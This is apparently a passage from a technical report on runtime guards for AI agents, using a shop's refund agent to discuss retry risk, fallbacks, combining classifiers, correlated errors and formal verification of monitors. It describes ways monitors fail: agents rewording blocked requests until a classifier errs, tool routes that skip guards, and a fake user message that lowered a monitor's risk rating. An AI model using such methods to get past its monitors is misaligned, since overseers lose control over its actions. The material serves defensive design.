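That error rate is for a single item, but an agent whose action is blocked will often try again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* calculates how retries affect the risk. Suppose a guard wrongly allows 5% of unsafe proposals, and an agent keeps submitting different unsafe proposals until one passes. If the guard's errors are independent, it blocks ten proposals in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so at least one gets through about 40% of the time. In general, for a miss rate α, the probability that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is 1 − (1 − α)*ᵏ*.

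| Tries | Same error every time | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The agent doesn't need to intend any harm, since agents normally try a different approach after a refusal. A system's place in the table depends on how much the proposals differ. A classifier with fixed settings will usually return the same verdict on the same text, so exact repeats add little risk, but rewording the request gives the classifier a new chance to make a mistake.

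#### Certifying a set of actions

The paper's remedy is for the guard to compute the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the agent's proposal. The agent may then take any action in the set, but no others. The error rate that matters is the probability that the set contains any unsafe action, because the worst possible agent will find such an action on its first try. If every action in the set is safe, repeated attempts add no risk. The paper proves that a guarantee covering every possible agent requires a limit on this probability, and that such a limit is enough to bound the risk of executing an unsafe proposal. Keeping the whole system safe also requires a sound fallback.

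For the broken kettle, the set could be every refund of up to £38 to the card used for the order, if the shop hasn't already refunded the order. The wrapper can compute this from the order records before it reads the agent's proposal. The agent then can't get £3,000 or send the money to another card, however it words its request.

The risks still add up over time. If each set has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an unsafe refund, the chance of an unsafe refund across 1,000 refunds is at most 1%, plus whatever risk remains in the fallback. The paper recommends making the guard a fixed calculation, which adds no random error of its own, so the remaining uncertainty is about the state, such as whether the order records are correct. If the state is uncertain, the guard should permit only actions that would be safe in every state that hasn't been ruled out.

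The guarantee also has a no-bypass condition, which requires every action to be in the set or be replaced by the fallback. An unchecked second route to the payment system breaks this condition, and so does a rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence, because an agent can always report high confidence. The agent's suggestions may remove actions from the set but must not add any.

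Existing toolkits do not always meet this condition. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents. According to Arcjet, a security company that sells a competing product, its documentation lists several kinds of tools that skip the SDK's tool guards, including tools hosted by OpenAI and the built-in tool for running shell commands. A developer who moved the shop's refund function from an ordinary tool to a hosted one could therefore remove its guard without changing any rule.

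#### Setting a retry budget

Where a learned guard is unavoidable, the operator can limit how many tries the agent gets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a limit for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the coding agent's tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The session limit matters because an agent can reset the count of consecutive blocks with any harmless action.

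In tests, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it. If its errors were independent, an attacker would have a 20% chance of getting at least one unsafe action through in three tries, and a 77% chance in twenty. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on ordinary traffic, and successive tries by one agent are probably not independent, so these figures only show how quickly the risk could grow.

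The human review that takes over when the budget runs out may be weaker than the classifier. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5%. The testers had no warning that anything was wrong, whereas a user whose agent has just been blocked three times has a reason to look carefully. The shop should make that reason obvious by showing its reviewers the blocked attempts alongside the new proposal.

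The shop can set its own budget using the worst case in the table, which is the number of tries multiplied by the miss rate. With a 5% miss rate and a 10% limit on the chance that an unsafe refund gets through, the agent gets two tries. The shop should count tries for each order and customer, because an attacker could reset a per-conversation count by starting a new conversation.

Fixed rules need a retry budget mainly to save time. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents that received only a bare refusal made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, and none of these calls ran, however often the agents repeated them. When the checker also returned the broken rule and a hint, blocked calls fell to 719, and the number of refused actions that the agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. Explaining a refusal therefore reduces retries, but the agents still did not properly complete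 most of the refused actions.

### When the evidence is the same either way

Some errors remain however well the guard works. Suppose two customers each report a broken kettle, with identical messages and order records, but one of them is lying. A guard that approves 90% of honest claims on this evidence must also approve 90% of dishonest ones, because it can't tell them apart.

The paper on generator-independent assurance expresses this as the inequality α + β + δ ≥ 1, where α is the chance of allowing the action when it is unsafe and β is the chance of blocking it when it is safe. δ measures how well the evidence separates the two cases, from 0 for identical evidence to 1 for evidence that always settles the question. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0, α is at least 0.9. If the shop raises δ to 0.6 by asking for a photo, α could be as low as 0.3.

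Neither a better classifier nor longer reasoning about the same messages can get below this limit without better evidence. The shop can look for an action that is acceptable in both cases, such as sending a prepaid return label and paying when the kettle arrives. It can also pass the case to staff, who may get more evidence by phone. Or it can pay small claims and accept the loss from the dishonest ones. That may be sensible for a £38 kettle, but it means accepting some unsafe actions, so the shop should cap the total.

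### Guards that run before or alongside the model

The proof also requires the check to finish before the action takes effect. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, guards on user input run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guard rejects the input. Developers can instead make the guard finish before the model starts, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

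The shop can keep most of the speed and avoid the risk by running the model and the classifier at the same time and holding every tool call until the classifier returns its verdict. If the classifier takes 0.4 seconds and the model takes two seconds to write its first tool call, the classifier adds no delay. If the verdict is "block", the wrapper discards the model's draft.

The wrapper can't take back streamed text that the customer has already read. A reply in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on the forum of the agent toolkit LangChain, warns that the stream stops only after the classifier returns its result. If the model produces 50 tokens a second and the classifier takes 0.8 seconds, the customer can see 40 tokens, or about 30 words, before the stream stops, which is enough to reveal someone's address.

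Checking each piece before sending it prevents this but may increase false alarms. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless replies that are 20 pieces long. The guard may also approve a piece that becomes misleading only when the next one arrives. The shop's policy of sending only complete messages avoids both problems but makes the wait longer.

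Waiting for the classifier can be unsafe. If a customer reports a stolen card, the order ships at 17:00, and staff need 20 minutes to place a hold by hand, the switching logic must give them the case by 16:40, whether or not the classifier has returned a result. A fixed time limit on each classifier call isn't enough here, because the time available depends on when the order ships.

### The cost of stepping in too often

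Switching to the fallback earlier gives it more time to act but interrupts more harmless work. The designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, ranked not interfering above preventing collisions, so they had to decide how late the system could act. Hobbs and colleagues describe how this priority became a measurable limit.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. From the results, engineers decided to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. The automatic recovery system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low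 flying, or turn the system off.

People switch off software guards too. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

In the shop, false alarms cost little unless they lead staff to turn the classifier off. Suppose the classifier blocks 1% of harmless refunds and catches 95% of unsafe ones. At the usual rate of two unsafe refunds per 1,000, it blocks about 12 refunds a day, 10 of them wrongly. Those 10 mistakes cost the shop £20. But if staff get tired of them and turn it off, the shop loses another £760 a day from the unsafe refunds the classifier would have caught.

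The shop can reduce needless blocks by putting the strictest check at the last moment before an action becomes irreversible. For a refund, this is the call to the payment system, and unlike an aircraft's designers, the shop knows exactly when it comes. The agent can look up the order and draft a reply before then. A pilot may turn Auto GCAS off, but in the shop only authorised staff, never the agent, should be able to turn the wrapper off.

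### Returning control

In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback stays in control forever once it takes over. For the shop, that would mean the fallback stayed in control even after a ten-minute outage ended. *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds two ways to return control. The switching logic can simulate the primary controller for a number of steps and switch back if none of them would trigger the fallback again. Or it can wait until the system is a set distance inside the boundary at which the fallback takes over.

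A system that switches back as soon as the original problem disappears may switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for switching back than for switching to the fallback. Another is to keep the fallback in place until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval.

Suppose the shop switches to the fallback whenever more than 5% of classifier calls fail in a minute. If the failure rate moves between 4% and 6%, customers may get the agent one minute and fixed replies the next. The shop could instead keep the fallback on until the rate has stayed below 1% for ten minutes. This delays about seven more refunds, at a cost of £14. Meanwhile, the wrapper can measure the rate by sending the classifier copies of proposed actions without acting on its verdicts. Phan and colleagues'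 primary controller similarly keeps proposing actions, and learning from its mistakes, while the fallback is in control.

If the check is exact, the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the switching logic still checks every action after the return. But if the check is a classifier that misses 5% of unsafe proposals, each return gives an agent following planted instructions another chance to get one through.

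The shop should therefore have different rules for switching back after an outage and after a block. After an outage, it may be enough that the classifier is working again. After a block, the text that caused it may still be in the conversation, and waiting ten minutes won't remove it. The shop can start a new conversation from the order records, leaving out the suspicious text, or ask a person to review the case. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, a user whose Claude Code session has reached its block limit resumes auto mode by approving the next action. The shop's reviewers should check the whole conversation, because one harmless action doesn't show that the rest is safe.

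Actions that waited during the outage need fresh checks. Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to the exact action and the current state of the records, and let the agent use each confirmation only once. The shop should likewise settle any half-finished steps and then run every guard again on each waiting refund, because the records or the limit may have changed. An hour's outage leaves about 42 refunds waiting, and the wrapper can release them a few at a time to avoid overloading the classifier. If the failure rate rises above 5% again, the fallback takes over and the remaining refunds stay on hold.

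## Combining several guards

The four guards in the shop's wrapper check different things, so each must be able to stop a refund by itself. A £3,000 refund breaks the refund limit but not the permission rule, and in a majority vote the guards that found nothing wrong would outvote the one that enforces the limit. Voting makes sense only among guards that check the same thing. If the shop adds a second or third classifier because the first seems to miss too many planted instructions, the benefit depends on how the wrapper merges their verdicts and how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

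### Three ways to merge verdicts

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of unsafe items and block 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either classifier can block an item on its own, an unsafe item gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a harmless item must pass both, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If both must agree to block an item, the false alarm rate falls to 0.02² = 0.04%, but an unsafe item gets through whenever either classifier misses it, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

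Two-out-of-three voting blocks an item when at least two of three classifiers vote to block it. An unsafe item gets through if exactly two miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. By the same calculation, false alarms fall to about 0.12%. The last column below uses the shop's earlier figures: 1,000 refunds a day, two of them unsafe, £400 per miss and £2 per false alarm.

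| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 2% | £120 |
| Either of two may block | 1% | 4% | £87 |
| Both of two must block | 19% | 0.04% | £153 |
| Two out of three must block | 2.8% | 0.12% | £25 |
| Any of three may block | 0.1% | 5.9% | £118 |

Voting is cheapest on an ordinary day. Compared with letting either of two classifiers block a refund, it costs about £14 more in missed unsafe refunds but saves about £77 in false alarms. Voting costs more than the either-may-block rule once more than about 1 refund in 95 is unsafe. During an attack in which 1 in 20 is unsafe, voting costs £562 per 1,000 refunds, while the either-may-block rule costs £275.

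The table also assumes three equally good classifiers. If they miss 2%, 10% and 30% of unsafe items, the vote misses 3.7%, so the shop would catch more by using the best one alone. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where three models read official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, so it protected the system from the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best. The test covered only nine substances.

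The code that merges the verdicts can also fail, and adding guards doesn't prevent that. If it wrongly releases 1% of the items it should block, the combined miss rate of two independent classifiers rises from 1% to about 2%. In the chemical example, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter failing 5% of the time would erase most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

### Failures with a common cause

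The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the guards fail independently. Engineers call a fault that disables several guards at once a common-cause failure, and they usually measure it with the beta factor. The beta-factor model splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group, and beta is the share that affect the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

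Suppose beta is 0.2 for the shop's two classifiers, each of which misses 10% of unsafe items. Then 2% of unsafe items are missed by both for a shared reason, and each classifier misses another 8% independently. Both therefore miss about 2% + (8% × 8%) = 2.6% of unsafe items, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent.

| Beta | Two guards, either may block | Three guards, any may block |
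|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |

At a beta of 0.2, no number of extra guards brings the miss rate below 2%, but two guards with a beta of 0.1 do. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly notes that when independent failures of protective barriers are rare, even a small common cause can account for most failures. It suggests building barriers that differ in what they measure or in their technology, signal paths or power sources.

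For software, the worst case is two identical copies. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every copy. Running the same classifier twice therefore adds little. Guards that look different can also share parts:

| Shared part | How it defeats both guards | How the shop could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both inherit the same blind spots | Make one guard a fixed rule |
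| Training data | Neither has seen a certain kind of attack | Train one on different examples |
| Provider | One outage or expired key removes both verdicts | Run one on the shop's own machines |
| Parser | It drops text before either guard reads it | Give each guard its own parser |
| Rule file | One bad update changes both | Update one guard at a time |

Guards with different product names can share a base model. *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard behaves much like Llama Guard because it is built on that model. A provider may also answer a request with a different model from the one requested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of safety judgements, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the field that records the serving model showed the change. A team that pays for two different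 guard models should log which model answered each request.

### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Two guards can also share an input. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

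A second computer running MCAS on the same sensor would have produced the same output as the first. Boeing's redesign instead compares readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison can show that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the aircraft flies on without MCAS.

The redesign amounts to a "both must agree" rule, which suits a layer that can crash the aircraft by acting when it shouldn't. The opposite rule, where either guard alone can hold a refund, suits the shop better because wrongly paying a refund costs far more than wrongly holding one.

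The shop would repeat the single-sensor mistake if both its classifiers read the agent's summary of a conversation. If the summary left out the planted instruction, neither classifier could find it. One of them should read the customer's original message.

### How often guard models miss the same items

Yang measured shared misses on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. The guards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the unsafe actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. That corresponds to a beta of about 0.46.

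With that much overlap, a second classifier is a poor purchase for the shop. The pair would miss about 4.9% of unsafe refunds. Their daily cost would be £118 if their false alarms were independent, or about £100 if their false alarms overlapped as much as their misses did, compared with £120 for one classifier. A second guard with the same error rates but independent mistakes would reduce the cost to £87.

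Using a second judge from another company did not help much in Yang's tests. A DeepSeek model's misses correlated with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as strongly as the Claude judges' misses correlated with one another. Earlier research on general question answering suggests why. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. As guard models improve, each may therefore miss less, but combining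 them may add less protection.

The rules did well in combination because they work differently from the judges, but this helps less when the rules themselves miss many unsafe actions. They missed 53% of 87 unsafe actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud identity. On risky shell code from another team, every guard missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judge came only about halfway to independence. Yang also used fixed test cases, whereas an attacker who knows both guards can look for cases that both miss.

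A guard's accuracy when tested alone doesn't show what it will add to other guards. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud systems, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extended rules caught nothing that the original rules and any three of the judges all missed. Before buying another guard, a shop should test it on the items its current guards miss.

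#### Panels of judges

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

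Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 amount to 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found that they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families helped somewhat.

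*Semantic Quorum Assurance* reports a much larger benefit from a mixed panel. A single agent checking its own proposal approved 18.5% of unsafe infrastructure changes, a panel whose members all used the same model approved 21.0%, and a mixed panel approved 0.3%. The first two figures are hard to compare because the same-model panel used a compact model and the single agent may have used a stronger one. The members of the mixed panel also had different jobs, such as security or backups, read different records, and in some cases could veto a change. When all members had the same generic job, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. Giving guards different questions and evidence may therefore matter more than getting them from different companies, though the scenarios were synthetic and these comparisons were preliminary.

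#### False alarms in an assembled stack

When any guard may block, shared errors have the advantage of adding less to the total number of false alarms, because the guards wrongly block some of the same items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found such an overlap among seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B. Tested one at a time, the safeguards led to refusals on 8% to 39% of 100 harmless prompts. Sixty percent of the prompts drew a refusal with at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals had been independent.

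But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so the others received different input than in their separate tests. Misses also differed from what the separate tests implied. In a version without the strongest guard, the expected attack success rate was 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. Newer models will have different rates, but a team whose guards edit text as well as block it has to test the whole stack, because it cannot calculate the combined rates from separate tests.

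### Weighted scores and vetoes

Some products combine verdicts by adding them into a risk score. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared this with a Runtime Assurance Contract, a policy that sets out what an agent may do given the evidence so far. Each mandatory check, or gate, in the contract returns pass, fail or unknown. An action goes ahead only if every gate that applies to it passes, so a good result on one gate cannot make up for a failure on another.

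The weighted score came from an example in a vendor's documentation. The example weights three risk signals at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks when the total reaches 0.6, so no signal can trigger a block alone. If the shop used these weights for its permission rule, refund limit and classifier, the £3,000 refund would score 0.30 and go through.

Zabolotnii tested both rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of 174 constructed cases, 87 contained a fault and 87 were harmless counterparts. The detectors looked for writes outside the permitted files, embedded passwords or keys, and tampering with tests. Of the 63 faulty changes that had to be blocked, the weighted score let through 56 and the every-gate rule let through none. The seven that the score stopped had each set off two detectors, whose weights added up to 0.70.

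The other 24 faulty changes needed human review. The score admitted all of them, and the every-gate rule admitted seven until Zabolotnii extended a detector to cover them. After this repair, the rule refused two harmless changes and the score refused none.

#### When the two rules agree

The score can be as strict as the every-gate rule if its threshold is low enough. With yes-or-no signals and positive weights, the two rules agree on every case exactly when the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. A case that sets off no signals then scores below the threshold, so both rules admit it. Any one signal blocks a case, as under the every-gate rule. If the threshold is higher than a signal's weight, a case that sets off only that signal gets through. The proof requires such a case for each signal, and the test set included them.

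The score gave the same result as the every-gate rule in all 174 cases, including the two false alarms, when its threshold was lowered to 0.05. An operator who wants this behaviour could still choose the every-gate rule, because a later change to the score's weights could remove the protection unnoticed.

Two-out-of-three voting is also a weighted score, with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. The threshold is deliberately above the smallest weight, so that two classifiers can outvote a third that raises a false alarm. This is reasonable when all three check for the same thing. The refund limit and the permission rule check for different things, so passing one should not make up for failing the other.

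The proof does not cover signals that vary continuously, such as a model's estimate of risk, which an attacker may be able to lower. Zabolotnii cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a monitor rated each tool call from 0 to 10 and stopped those rated 3 or above. Adding a fake user message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and the action passed in 12 of 30 runs. The monitor read the fake message in the same text it was rating, so it had no separate evidence to check the message against.

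### What no merging rule can repair

The every-gate rule got its perfect result on cases written by the person who built the gates. Zabolotnii therefore had OpenAI's Codex write another 124 cases, giving it only the written policy, not the gates or the earlier cases. Of the 79 faulty changes among them, the every-gate rule admitted 35. The strict version of the weighted score admitted the same 35, and the vendor's version admitted 78.

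Zabolotnii then reviewed all 35 misses. Two got through only because the test program had not created a file link that the change depended on, and the gates stopped both once the link existed. Eleven contained placeholder passwords that the scanner is designed to ignore, and six weakened a test in a way the gates were not meant to catch. Counting the first two as caught and excluding the other 17 leaves 16 misses among 62 faulty changes, or 26%. These 16 included passwords hidden in connection addresses and ways of switching off whole groups of tests.

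The 26% fairly measures whether the detectors did their stated job. An operator should also look at the 35, because a weakened test does the same damage whether or not a detector's specification covers it.

Both strict rules failed on the same cases because a merging rule uses only the detectors' outputs. An unsafe change that sets off no detector produces the same outputs as an ordinary harmless change, so no rule can block one without blocking the other, as with the two identical kettle claims. Kohli found a similar limit with panels: more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they had access to the correct answers. The shop can close a gap in its guards only by adding a detector, giving an existing one better evidence, or removing the agent's ability to take the action.

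### Merging an "unknown"

Under the Runtime Assurance Contract, an unknown verdict from a mandatory gate blocks the action, just as a failure does. The wrapper may then retry, switch to another component, ask a person, hold the action or stop. Retries have a fixed limit, and if no qualified reviewer can answer in time, the action waits or stops. A gate that doesn't apply to an action counts as passed only if the policy records why. The shop's outage plan fits this scheme if the policy makes the classifier mandatory for refunds but not for lookups.

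A weighted score makes it easy to mistake a crashed guard for one that found nothing. If the program leaves the missing signal out of the sum, the total is the same in both cases.

A voting wrapper also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Suppose one of the shop's three classifiers goes down, and the classifiers' errors are independent. If the wrapper still requires two votes to block, both remaining classifiers must agree, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%. If the wrapper counts the missing verdict as a vote to block, either remaining classifier can stop the refund, which gives 1% misses and 4% false alarms. The second rule suits refunds. If two classifiers are down, it holds every refund, because the two missing verdicts are enough to block.

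Every mandatory guard also adds downtime. If three guards are each unavailable for nine hours a year and their outages never coincide, refunds will be held for up to 27 hours a year. If all three depend on one provider, the total may stay near nine hours, but the shop has none of them during that time. When refunds wait for missing verdicts, sharing a provider can therefore reduce the wait, although the guards may still share blind spots when they are working.

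A reviewer's approval under the contract, like a customer's confirmation in *LEANGUARD*, holds only for the exact action, evidence and policy version that the reviewer saw. The full contract produced the specified decision in all 18 scripted sequences. A version that used only the current state of the gates did so in 12, and one that accepted old approvals after a change did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected decisions, so the result shows what the extra records are for but doesn't measure how often they would matter in real use.

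Some guards can return "review" to refer a decision to a person. One of Yang's judges did this for 47 of the 560 unsafe actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed, and the choice of how to count them reversed five of the study's conclusions. The lower figure applies to the shop's refunds if the wrapper holds each refund marked "review" until staff decide, and they decide correctly. The higher figure applies if the wrapper only logs "review" and pays the refund.

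## Proving that the wrapper does what its rules say

Zabolotnii's 18 scripted sequences tested a wrapper's rules only on cases that one person had thought of. A proof can cover every case if someone can state exactly what the wrapper should do and the proof's assumptions hold. "The wrapper is safe" is too vague to prove, but a team can prove or refute at least five narrower claims.

### Five claims that a proof can settle

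| Claim | Suitable method | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes the guards | Types and interface restrictions | No other program can reach the payment system |
| The guard's code implements its rule | Constraint solving | The rule is the right one, and the compiler works |
| The guard always finishes in time | Worst-case timing analysis | Known hardware, limited input, no network calls |
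| An error or "unknown" leads to the chosen response | Model checking | The model includes every error the code can meet |
| The fallback stays available | Model checking of the switch and its dependencies | Enough staff and capacity |

A reference monitor must always be invoked. The shop can enforce this in code by writing a payment function that accepts only an `ApprovedRefund` object, which only the wrapper can create. The compiler then rejects any program that tries to pay a refund without one. Python does not enforce types this strictly, so a shop that uses it should run the agent as a separate program without the payment credentials.

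A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. To check the refund limit, the shop uses the solver to look for an amount on which the code and the rule disagree. If the rule allows refunds of up to £50 but the code allows only refunds under £50, the solver returns £50. If the solver proves that no such amount exists, the code and the rule agree on every amount.

Worst-case timing analysis finds the slowest path through the compiled code on a particular processor. The refund limit is easy to analyze because it has no loops. The personal-data scan needs a cap on message length, because some pattern-matching programs slow down enormously on certain long texts. Nobody can prove how long a classifier on another company's servers will take to answer. But a local timer can end the wait, so the shop can prove that the wrapper has either a verdict or an "unknown" within five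 seconds.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, keeps a fallback usable with a version of the Simplex rule. Its switching logic runs only at fixed intervals, so the unverified controller may stay in charge only if nothing it could do before the next check would take the robot out of the recoverable set. In the shop, the equivalent claim is that staff can take over all open cases whenever the agent stops. This depends on staffing, so the proof must state its assumptions, such as six reviewers on duty and no more than average traffic. Some systems have no single fallback to prove anything about, a point *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) makes about agents that work on long-lived engineering designs and simulations.

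### ModelPlex: deriving a check from a proof

A correct proof may rest on a model that doesn't match the real system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make any car safer if its file were renamed "car". *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) details a method of the same name that addresses this problem. The method derives a run-time check from the proved model to test whether the real system is still behaving as modeled.

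Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most *m* litres and currently contains *x*. A controller sets the flow *f* in litres per second, with negative values draining the tank, and can change it at least once every *ε* seconds. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 up to (*m* − *x*)/*ε*. Even the largest permitted inflow can add only *m* − *x* litres before the controller next acts, which would exactly fill the tank. Mitsch and Platzer prove from this that a tank whose level starts between empty and full stays within those limits.

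The real controller may be a different program, and a real valve can stick. ModelPlex therefore asks a theorem prover whether the model could have produced the step that the sensors observed. The prover cannot answer in advance, because the answer depends on the measurements, but it can simplify the question until only arithmetic is left. That arithmetic becomes the monitor. If *t* is the time since the last reading and *x*⁺ is the new level, it checks that:

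- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*
- *x*⁺ = *x* + *ft*
- *x* and *x*⁺ are not negative, and *t* is between 0 and *ε*.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.8, and has a controller that runs every half second. The highest permitted inflow is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 litres per second. If the controller commands 1 litre per second, the monitor rejects the command and a proved fallback action replaces it. A monitor that checked just whether the tank had overflowed would react only after the level reached 10.3 litres.

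Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor, the tank is safe at every reading. The proof is by induction. Each passing pair is a step that the model allows, and no sequence of allowed steps leads to an overflow. Deriving the monitor automatically also avoids mistakes people make when writing one by hand. For example, the model sets its clock to zero at the start of each step, so a programmer might wrongly require the measured time to be zero.

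Comparing readings with the model detects a stuck valve only after the water has moved. ModelPlex therefore also derives a predictive monitor that allows for a limited deviation from the model. No guarantee is possible without some limit on the deviation. If the true inflow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the highest safe command in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

The shop already checks each small refund against its £500 limit for classifier outages. The wrapper can also detect deviations by comparing the payment provider's total with its own after each payment. If the wrapper had paid £450 and then pays £38, the provider's total should be £488. A total of £526 would mean that another £38 had gone out by a route the wrapper does not track, or that the provider had paid the same refund twice. The wrapper should then stop all refunds, because the proof no longer applies.

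ModelPlex produces a formula, and a programmer or compiler could still make a mistake when turning it into a running program. To rule out such mistakes, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used three theorem provers to extend the proof to the executable code, which they ran on commodity robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and the monitors check this as the robot runs.

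### Copilot: checking the compiled guard

Copilot is a language for writing monitors that NASA has used on experimental drones and rovers, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026). An engineer writes a short rule, and Copilot translates it into a C program. Copilot's documentation states that this program uses constant time and memory, which makes it much easier to prove that the monitor finishes in time.

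Translating a rule into a program could introduce errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks each translated program against its original rule. This takes much less work than proving that the translator is correct for every possible rule, and the team finished the project in just under a year.

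One example verified with CopilotVerifier is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The rule treats the readings as an endless sequence, but the C program keeps only five, overwriting the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier proves that the rule and the program start with the same five values, that if they match before a step they also match after it, and that they call the same functions with the same arguments. By induction, they behave identically forever. The proof consists of 44 small goals for a constraint solver. Thirty check that the program stays within the bounds of its five-item list, ten compare stored values, and four concern the calls that turn the heating on or off.

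While developing CopilotVerifier on Copilot's test examples, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. The Copilot developers have since fixed them. The proof still relies on the C compiler, the verifier's models of the two languages, and the functions that the monitor calls. For instance, it holds only if those functions never overwrite the monitor's memory.

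NASA describes the whole job as choosing what to record, generating the monitor, writing a handler that steers the system to a safe state, and installing the result. CopilotVerifier checks only the generated monitor. In a wrapper, the handler decides what happens after a timeout, so a refund can still go through unchecked even if the guard works perfectly.

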